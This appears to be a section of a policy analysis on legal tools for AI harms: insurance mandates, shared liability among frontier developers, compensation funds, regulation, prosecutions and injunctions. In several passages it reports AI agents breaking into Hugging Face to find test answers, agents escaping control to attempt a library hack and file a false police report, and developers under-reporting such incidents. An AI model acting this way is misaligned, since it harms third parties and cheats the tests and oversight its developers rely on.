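Compulsory insurance makes a company pay a premium for losses it would otherwise have escaped. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this with a rule that bars anyone whose own assets fall below a set amount from taking part in the activity. Under the usual insurance rule, a company's assets and coverage must together reach the required sum, so a company with enough assets need not buy insurance.

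The table applies several rules to the strictly liable company from the earlier examples, which has $30 million in assets and might cause $100 million of harm. Insurers in this example charge a fair price. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Care | Chance of accident | Premium | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1.10 | 3.3% | None | 2.10 | 4.43 |
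| Assets plus cover of 100; insurer sees care | 2.30 | 1.0% | 0.71 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Assets plus cover of 100; insurer cannot see care | 1.01 | 3.7% | 2.66 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Full cover of 100; insurer cannot see care | 0 | 10.0% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

An insurer that can see how careful the company is will lower the premium when the company spends more on safety. The company then takes the best level of care, as it would if it could pay for all the harm itself.

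If the insurer cannot see how much care the company takes, the premium is the same whatever the company does. Paying it also leaves the company with less to lose, so care falls slightly, from 1.10 to 1.01. However, the company now faces the whole cost of its tool, so it launches only if the tool would earn more than $4.66 million, compared with $2.10 million without the requirement. Requiring full cover is far worse for safety, because an accident then costs the company nothing beyond the premium it has already paid.

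A minimum asset rule of $100 million would exclude this company even if its tool were worth $20 million. Shavell concludes that the best minimum is always lower than the harm. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and some people would gain 5 from it while others would gain 15. A minimum of 50 in assets keeps out the people who would gain 5, but it also keeps out anyone with less than 50 who would gain 15. Requiring insurance coverage of 100 costs each person 10, which deters those who would gain 5 and admits those who would gain 15 and can afford the premium.

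Minimum asset requirements can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot see how careful people are. In Shavell's other example, people with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 to cut the chance of a 100 loss from 15% to 10%. This saves them 2.50 in expected payments, so they take care. If the law makes them insure most of the remaining harm, the premium reduces their assets to about 46. Care then saves them only about 2.32, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking it.

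Shavell worries less that these requirements will shut out companies than that they will shut out individuals, because a company with a profitable project can borrow the money for its premium. He also thinks they tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the company's own customers, who can refuse to buy. The case for them is strongest when a company endangers strangers, as a nudify app does.

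### Oil wells in Texas

An unplugged oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater, and drillers in Texas could once go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to the state. A 2001 law required them to buy coverage for damage beyond their own assets. This was usually a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay up to a fixed sum if the driller does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to a driller's finances and safety record.

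Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start to measure its effects. Texas assigns each driller a month to renew its annual licence, and the requirement applied from a driller's first renewal after March 2002. For a year, he could therefore compare drillers that already needed a bond with drillers that did not yet need one.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 14.9% of drillers left the industry in the year the bond requirement took effect, up from 9.2% the year before. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of drillers, who each sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year, and hardly changed among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of drillers produced about 5% less once they needed a bond, while renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect on output.

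Safety improved as well. Drillers leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Well blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout estimates are the least certain, because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual drillers.

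The rule worked partly by removing the drillers with the worst environmental records. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Shavell feared that a requirement would shut out small firms that ought to operate, but this seems not to have mattered much here. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

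Despite the improvement, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for plugging and cleaning up such wells has reached a record $202 million. A Texas driller with 100 wells can cover all of them with a $250,000 bond, or $2,500 a well. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states the required bonds would not pay for plugging an average orphaned well.

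Drillers also sell ageing wells to smaller companies. Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?* reports that wells are less likely to be properly cleaned up after a sale, and recommends adequate cover from the start of a well's life. An AI company could likewise sell an old or risky model to a buyer with no money. Requiring cover from the model's first release, and from any later buyer, would make such sales less attractive.

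Texas also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because nobody can pump oil there without a licence and a well that inspectors can visit. A nudify app run from Minsk needs neither, so an insurance requirement would affect it only if app stores, hosts or payment companies had to ask for proof of cover.

### What an AI insurer would have to see, price and refuse

Insurance makes a company less careful unless the insurer acts to prevent this. Trout says insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, require particular precautions or reject claims from customers who broke the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. In one study of American motorists, drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

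The evidence on pollution is more mixed. Trout finds that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases it, while insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, tends to reduce them. Insurers work harder to prevent harm when a single claim could cause them a large loss.

An AI insurer would have trouble telling how careful a developer is, because almost everyone who could judge a frontier model's safety works for the industry. It would probably base premiums on things it could check easily, such as how many people use the model and in what kinds of business. A developer that tested its models twice as thoroughly might pay the same premium. Such a premium would do little to encourage care, but it would make wide release more expensive, much as in the third row of the table.

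Insurers could also require precautions without calculating exactly how much each one should lower the premium. Many cyber insurers will not cover a company unless its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in. An AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email take control of an AI system.

Pricing AI insurance is difficult because there are few past losses to learn from. Insurers have done reasonably well with known dangers that they could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with dangers they had not thought about, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attacks caused ruinous losses, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government stepped in. Trout expects insurers to charge about 6–10% of the sum insured for AI catastrophe cover, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical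 cyber insurance. A $100 million AI policy would cost $6–10 million a year, while the same amount of cyber cover would cost $50,000–500,000.

Insurers should refuse to cover some risks, such as an app that exists to make fake nudes, because the operator's ordinary business is deliberate harm. If the law required operators to carry insurance, that refusal would amount to a ban on any such operator within the law's reach.

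Insurers can also reduce what their customers owe without reducing harm, because a liability insurer profits equally whether an accident never happens or nobody can prove it. Trout cites research reporting that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about security failures hidden. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

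Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI. A developer's professional liability policy might pay if its AI agent gave bad advice, and a general liability policy might pay if an AI system inside a machine injured somebody. Brokers told Trout that existing policies would probably cover most AI losses seen so far. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

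Insurers began to close that gap in 2025. W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. It would rule out coverage for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. AIG also filed exclusions with regulators but said it had no plans to use them.

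Specialist policies appeared at the same time. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, launched that July to certify and insure AI agents. The company did not fund his paper, but it would benefit from laws requiring insurance.

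The largest developers need far more cover than these products offer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle the book piracy lawsuit. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

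When an insurance policy excludes a harm, a company that can pay its own damages has a stronger reason to prevent it. Shavell notes that a ban on liability insurance can increase care for this reason. But an exclusion does not give an operator without assets any more reason to be careful, and its victims can no longer collect from the policy.

### A requirement for the largest developers

Trout proposes an insurance requirement limited to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover, and its insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological and nuclear harm. He contrasts this with requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Under that broader requirement, insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn the right price from claims, so they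 would do little to prevent accidents.

He would also forbid "captives", insurance subsidiaries that cover only their own parent. Large technology companies already have them, and a captive is unlikely to oppose its parent.

After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few to sell several hundred million dollars of cover at a high price, but hardly any to sell much more than $500 million. Legislators would therefore have to encourage AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly if the developers refused. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about two days of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

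The $2 billion of cover would pay for only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster and would add little to what the owners of a $500 billion company already stand to lose. If the insurer pays first, the developer escapes up to $2 billion of losses that it could have paid itself. Trout reports that Weil would rather have the insurer pay only after the company's own assets run out. For the richest developers, the insurer would then start paying only after hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, when another $2 billion would hardly matter.

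The benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspectors. Trout's argument is plausible, because a mutual that could lose $2 billion on one accident would have good reason to hire experts and use them. But the developers it insures would also own it. Under negligence, courts judge a developer partly by what other developers do, so an insurer that covers all of them might prefer not to raise the industry's standards.

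### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He takes the idea from US state insurance guaranty funds. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers' claims, usually in proportion to their premiums and up to a limit.

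Friedman would set each developer's share by its riskiness, using a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. He hopes developers would then watch each other, since they know more than regulators about what their competitors are doing and can act faster. They might agree on outside audits, share safety tools that no company could profit from alone, or set up a mutual insurer like the ones that many large American law firms own.

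Suppose a developer that can pay $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, and four rivals must cover the remaining $80 billion in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the chance of such a disaster is one in 1,000 a year, the rivals together expect to pay $80 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would save them $40 million. If it cost $20 million, the group would gain by buying it, but even the rival with the largest share would save only $16 million, so none would buy it alone and each would prefer that the others pay.

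The rivals could solve this by agreeing to split the cost, but agreements among competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman expects courts to accept genuine safety agreements, because courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests the statute include an express exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would be risky, since established developers could use "safety" standards to keep out newcomers or agree to delay products that customers want. An exemption limited to audits and the exchange of safety information would carry less of that risk.

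Critics might also object that a developer will take more risks if its rivals have to pay for them. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the developer at fault has used up everything it has. Its owners would then lose as much as they do now, so the rule would not make them less careful, though it would not directly make them more careful either. The rivals would have to get the developer to take more care, but they can inspect it or raise its premium only if it has agreed to let them.

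Friedman is tempted to relax this condition for a developer close to a safety breakthrough, because its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company if it collapsed. But every developer in trouble would claim to be close to one, so the exception could easily end up covering them all.

Experience with the state guaranty funds is discouraging. The economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that after states created the funds, insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments, while mutual insurers did not. Competitors evidently did not watch each other closely enough to prevent this, even with state regulators also inspecting insurers' finances. Many states let insurers recover their contributions through higher premiums or lower taxes, which gives them less reason to watch each other.

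The funds also deal with much smaller sums. Many states limit an insurer's contribution to about 2% of its premiums a year. At that rate, five AI developers with combined annual revenue of $200 billion would raise $4 billion a year and need 20 years to pay $80 billion. Without a limit, the bill might bankrupt the rivals too, particularly if the disaster had already scared off their investors.

Friedman's formula also measures a developer's size better than its safety. A developer that halved the chance of a disaster by testing its models more carefully would use the same computing power and earn the same revenue, so its share would not change. Audit results would be a better basis for setting shares, but someone would have to produce audits that the developers trusted.

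### Nuclear plants

The closest working example of shared liability is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover nuclear power plants. Each plant site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every commercial reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.

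The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if the money runs out, but victims have no right to more. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion, so $16 billion could fall far short.

The private insurer rewards safety by inspecting each plant and charging safer ones less, but the shared layer charges every reactor the same after another plant's accident, however well each is run. Each reactor's owner bears only about 1% of the shared layer, so it has little reason to spend money checking the other 94 reactors.

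Nuclear operators monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Fear of new regulation and public hostility probably did more than the shared layer to bring the operators together, though Friedman could cite the institute as evidence that shared exposure works. Claims from the accident came to about $71 million, which private insurance covered, so no other operator had to contribute.

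A similar scheme for AI would have fewer members. If there were five, each developer would have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total, but each would have much more reason to watch the others because it would bear a fifth of the shared cost. The scheme would still help only victims who could identify the developer responsible, whereas victims of a nuclear accident can almost always identify the plant responsible.

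### Uninsured and untraced drivers

In Britain, a fund run by the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates road accident victims when the driver cannot pay or cannot be identified. The insurance industry set up the Bureau in 1946, and every motor insurer must belong to it. Drivers must carry insurance, but if an uninsured driver injures someone, the victim can claim from the Bureau, which may then try to recover the money from the driver. If a driver hits someone and disappears, the Bureau investigates the accident and decides what the victim should get, because there is nobody to sue.

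The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau pays for property damage by untraced drivers only in limited circumstances, because otherwise anyone with a dented car could blame a stranger. A fund for victims of anonymous deepfakes would face a similar problem, since claimants could make the images themselves. The fund would need investigators who could compel websites to produce records, and they might find wrongdoers whom a victim without a lawyer could not.

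Insurers fund the Bureau according to how much motor business they do, and pass the cost on to customers. Uninsured drivers contribute nothing in advance and untraced drivers never contribute, so the fund deters neither. Deterrence comes mainly from the police, who can check number plates against the Bureau's database and seize uninsured cars. Trout makes the same criticism of the American oil spill fund, which draws most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so that careful and careless shippers pay the same.

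AI legislators could create a fund like the Bureau, and the European Union's new product liability directive lets member states use such schemes when nobody liable can pay. Whether the fund prevented any harm would depend on how it collected its money. Suppose ten developers with equal revenue pay for a fund that gives $5,000 each to 10,000 victims of fake nudes a year. Each developer contributes $5 million. One of them could buy a filter for $10 million that would spare 4,000 victims and save the fund $20 million. That developer's own contribution would fall by only $2 million, so it would not buy the filter.

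If each developer instead compensated the victims of its own model, it would buy the filter because it would keep the full $20 million in savings. But investigators usually cannot tell which model made an image. The fund could test every model each year to see how easily people can use it to make nude images of strangers, and charge developers according to the results. Testing would be less exact than tracing each image, and developers might train their models to pass the test. Developers with filters that work would still pay less, even when nobody finds the person who typed the request.

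## Regulators, prosecutors and suits to stop harm in advance

A fund that charges developers based on their models' test results needs an official with the power to run the tests. That official could also order developers to install a filter, whether or not any victim sued. Safety regulation works this way. A regulator sets rules in advance, and a company that breaks them faces a penalty even if it has hurt nobody.

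### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two systems on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer would escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

A company tends to know more than any official about what its product might do and what a safeguard would cost, which usually favours liability over regulation. Liability lets the company decide which safeguards to use and makes it pay for any harm that results. A regulator that knows less may require a useless precaution or miss a cheap one.

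Empty pockets and escape favour regulation. Both weaken the threat of damages, but a regulator can insist on the precaution anyway.

Liability also usually costs less to administer than regulation. Courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose inspecting 1,000 companies costs $20,000 each per year, or $20 million in all. If those companies cause ten accidents a year and each lawsuit costs $500,000, the lawsuits cost only $5 million.

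The table applies the four points to the five settings from the first section.

| Setting | Who understands the risk | Can the wrongdoer pay? | Would the wrongdoer escape suit? | Cost of checking in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user of an image tool | Anyone can see it | Rarely | Usually | Very high for users, low for toolmakers |
| Small or offshore app | Anyone can see it | No | Often | Low per site, but sites multiply |
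| Frontier developer and a catastrophe | The developer | Only up to its own value | No | High per company, but few companies |
| Agent with no identifiable operator | Perhaps nobody | Unknown | Usually | Very high for operators, lower for hosts |
| Small harms to many people | The company | Usually | Usually, since each claim is too small | Low, since one case covers everyone |

Nudify apps are the easiest case for a direct rule, because an official needs no technical knowledge to see that an app for undressing strangers in photographs will harm them. Enforcing a ban in Minsk would be harder. Regulators can also act on harms too small for any one victim to sue over, for example by fining a company for 1,000 lost gym places. The hardest case is an agent whose operator cannot be found. If nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, its operator cannot learn from a rule or a lawsuit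 which precaution to take. A regulator may achieve most by requiring the identifiers and logs that would let a victim find the operator.

Frontier developers know far more than officials and victims can find them, which favors private suits, but they could not pay for the worst disasters, which favors regulation. Shavell thinks that courts should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. By that reasoning, private suits should handle the everyday harms of frontier models and regulators should handle the catastrophes.

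American rules for AI catastrophes are still weak. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. It has no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Private suits have an advantage over rules when the developer can foresee a danger that officials cannot. Few regulators would have thought to forbid hundreds of agents from breaking into another company to look for the answers to a test, which is what Hugging Face believes OpenAI's agents did in July. A developer that expects to pay for any break-in has a reason to look for such dangers itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still choose regulation over private suits if they could have only one.

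Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Suppose two companies each have a 0.10·e^(−x) chance of an accident after spending x million dollars on care, as in the earlier examples. The small company could do $40 million of harm but has only $15 million. The large one could do $160 million of harm and can pay for all of it. The regulator cannot tell which is which, so it has to require the same care from both.

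| Rule | Care by the small company | Care by the large company | Total care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0.41 | 2.77 | 6.84 |
| Required care of 2.30, no liability | 2.30 | 2.30 | 6.61 |
| Required care of 1.39, plus liability | 1.39 | 2.77 | 6.16 |

A regulator can set a lower minimum standard when companies are also liable for harm, because the threat of damages already makes large companies careful. The minimum then only has to suit the companies that lawsuits don't deter.

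### Prison for people with no money

Criminal law is the classic answer to wrongdoers without assets, because almost everyone has liberty to lose. A man with $2,000 in savings loses $2,000 whether a court awards his victim $20,000 or $2 million. Suppose he would give up $60,000 to avoid a year in prison. If one such man in ten is caught, the threat of prison is equivalent to an average loss of $6,000, compared with $200 for the threat of a lawsuit. If only one in 1,000 is caught, the prison figure falls to $60, so criminal law does not solve the problem of anonymity.

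Prison is also an expensive way to deter people. Damages move money from the wrongdoer to the victim, while a prison sentence costs taxpayers money and gives the victim nothing. That is a reason to reserve prison for people whom the threat of damages cannot deter.

In the survey described earlier, the law students who ignored the threat of a lawsuit did respond to the threat of punishment, so criminal law may deter individuals better even when they have money. But prosecutors, unlike plaintiffs, must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and they often must show intent. The Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for publishing a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. A man whose AI agent published something without his knowledge would probably have committed no crime.

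Prison is also an unlikely punishment for some of the people most involved. A juvenile court gave the two boys in Lancaster probation. The siblings whom the New Jersey teenager accuses of running ClothOff apparently live in Belarus, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. A frontier developer is a company and cannot be imprisoned, though its managers can.

### Seizing websites

Police can obtain warrants and ask foreign police for help, so they can find people whom a private plaintiff never would. In June 2026 the US government seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. TechSpot reports that Italian police had alerted the Americans and passed evidence to France under a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice and accuse him of being an administrator of CFake. Investigators counted about 300,000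 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people.

One operation therefore helped 14,000 people, most of whom could not have named a defendant. In the site's terms, its operators had invited any upset celebrity to get in touch, then asked why she minded when nearly every other famous woman was there too. But the site also had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, and unless investigators pursue its users, they will have lost only access to the site.

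In September New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites, which showed fake sexual images of about 1,200 people. gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) mentions no arrests. If the operators are still free and anonymous, they can open new sites, as the criminal groups that Microsoft and Google sued have done.

San Francisco used a civil suit instead. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. One operator, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. No private plaintiff has done as well against such sites, and Chiu succeeded mostly by making the business harder to run. The remaining demand evidently moved elsewhere, since two years later his office wrote to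 Apple and Google about 13 nudify apps in their stores.

### Fines that nobody collects

Public bodies have no special power to collect money from people who have none or cannot be found. By 2019 the FCC had collected $6,790 of the fines it had imposed on robocallers, or about one dollar in every 30,000. The Federal Trade Commission did better, but The Wall Street Journal found that it had collected only $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it since 2004.

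Part of the explanation is legal, since the FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines and has to ask the Justice Department to do it. But the main reason is that many robocallers are abroad or have no money, which also stops private plaintiffs.

The wrongdoer was known in a 2024 case involving AI. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The FCC fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million and promised to check its customers' identities more carefully.

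Lingo was the more useful target, for the same reasons that gatekeepers are useful targets in private suits. A regulator can go further than a private plaintiff because it can license gatekeepers. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 phone companies from its register of companies that had filed proper plans against robocalls. Other carriers must refuse calls from companies that are not on the register, so removal harms a company even if the FCC collects no money from it.

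### States that ask for an order

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored warning signs, and that it misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

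Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and it lets a court order the defendant to remove the danger. He wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation.

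The penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every five minutes. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting $1,250 for each piece of misleading marketing material for its pelvic implants. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it far more than the claim over the hacking.

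Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but they would probably be small by OpenAI's standards. The agents reached five customer datasets and did not touch the platform's other customer-facing products. A private award would be based on that damage, while the state is asking the court to address what future agents might do.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. In September it asked the court to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company had outside oversight, as Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). The judge has not ruled on the request, so if the suit caused the pause,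 it did so without an order. The July attack had also given OpenAI good reason to stop.

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That would put his own fortune at risk, which a judgment against the company cannot do. Eight more states sued in October and want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Researchers have no agreed test for this, so it is hard to see what evidence would satisfy a judge.

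These suits can be slow. The first three months of Florida's case went largely to deciding whether to hold it in federal or state court, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In a California public nuisance case over lead paint, local governments sued in 2000 and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

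### Who may sue to prevent a disaster

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division four days before Bonta did, also in San Francisco. They want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones. They are not asking for money.

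The plaintiffs have to show standing, a personal stake in the dispute that entitles them to sue. Someone injured by a product clearly has it, but a person who fears that AI will kill everybody shares that fear with the whole population, and courts usually leave such grievances to elected officials. In September, lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue before disaster struck.

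California is a relatively good place to try. Until 2004 anybody could sue under its Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court loosened this limit for organisations in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. Evans describes in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* how the association's staff wrote a guide for members, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and complained to regulators about the insurer's policy on terminating doctors' contracts.

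The court held that such costs give an organisation standing if it already had a genuine mission that the practice threatens. At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) notes that money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The nonprofits plead their case to fit this rule. One, Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The companies will presumably ask what its mission was before then, and whether it would have spent the money if nobody had planned to sue.

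Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court threw out anti-abortion doctors' challenge to the approval of an abortion pill, and said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A federal plaintiff who fears a future injury must also show that it is imminent or that the risk is substantial.

Bonta has none of these problems because, as attorney general, he can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. He also had better evidence. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, citing 80 incidents. By contrast, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on news reports and public statements by the companies' leaders.

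### What an order can do and what it takes to get one

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is not limited by the defendant's assets the way damages are. In the earlier examples, a company with $30 million spends only $1.10 million on care. If a court orders it to install $2.30 million of safeguards, it must comply or face fines and possibly jail for its managers. A defendant's lack of assets can even help the plaintiff, because American judges ordinarily grant an injunction only if money would be an inadequate remedy, and damages that the defendant could never pay look inadequate.

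For catastrophes, the timing of a suit matters more than the money, since nobody can sue after an extinction. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning, in a recent filing to investors, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages awarded afterwards would be no use to anyone.

But proof is also a problem for injunctions, and may be a bigger one. A jury can at least see the harm after an accident, while a judge deciding whether to prevent one has to estimate how likely it is. Suppose that halting frontier development for a year would cost society $50 billion in lost benefits, and that a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The halt is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points.

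The nonprofits' most striking evidence is the defendants' own words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, far above one in 200. But his estimate covers the whole future of AI, while the judge needs to know how much of that danger next year's models from these five companies would add. The complaint also lists incidents in which agents acted without human control, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents prove that the companies lose control of agents, but they are much weaker evidence about a disaster a million times larger.

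Narrower orders need much less proof. If better isolation of test environments cost $100 million, it would be worth ordering even if it cut the chance of the same disaster by only one in 100,000. Such an order would also be easier to supervise. A judge who banned "more capable" systems would have to decide, without a staff of engineers, whether a new model that is better at mathematics and worse at law is more capable. A halt would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers could continue. The nonprofits' suit seems unlikely to produce the order they want, and California's has a better chance of producing a useful one.

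An order against an anonymous operator still works only if it binds a host, domain registry or app store.

### How public and private enforcement help and hinder each other

Private suits can uncover information that companies have kept from regulators. In 1999 the lawyer Robert Bilott sued DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying. The documents DuPont had to hand over showed how much it knew about the dangers of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Bilott sent them to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. Most cases settle, and settlements that keep the evidence secret remove this benefit.

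Public suits can also inform private ones. If more than 50 of OpenAI's incidents were unknown to the public, some of the people they affected may learn from California's suit that they have a claim. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. A court finding that the attack was foreseeable would help private plaintiffs, who must prove foreseeability in a negligence case.

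Rules also make private suits easier to win, because breaking one is strong evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this matters most where regulators have trouble detecting violations, since the developer then has to worry about suits from victims as well as enforcement by the regulator. Complying with a rule usually helps a developer in court but doesn't fully protect it. A company that meets the legal minimum can still be negligent if it skips a precaution the rest of the industry takes.

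But negligence suits can make a regulator's work harder. A developer that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so it may prefer not to investigate. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to document risks, or let them use the documents as evidence that they took care.

Public penalties can also reduce what victims recover. If a company has $30 million and owes its victims $100 million, a $20 million fine that the state collects first leaves them $10 million. The fine adds nothing to deterrence, because the company would have lost everything anyway.

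Regulation and private suits conflict most when a legislature bars all private suits against companies that follow the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a defence would leave developers little reason to do more than the rules require, and could keep safety practices from changing while researchers are still working out what is safe. American law gives similar protection to the makers of some medical products but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration approved after a full review. A year later it upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an approved drug. The Court reasoned in part that a manufacturer knows more about its drug than the agency does, especially once patients are taking it.

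Shavell's point about knowledge applies with more force to frontier AI, where agencies have few experts and models change every few months. If legislators offer developers a compliance defence, they could limit it to dangers that the developer had disclosed to the regulator. A developer that had not reported 50 incidents would then be unable to use the defence if another one hurt somebody.

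## Who may sue under AI laws and bills

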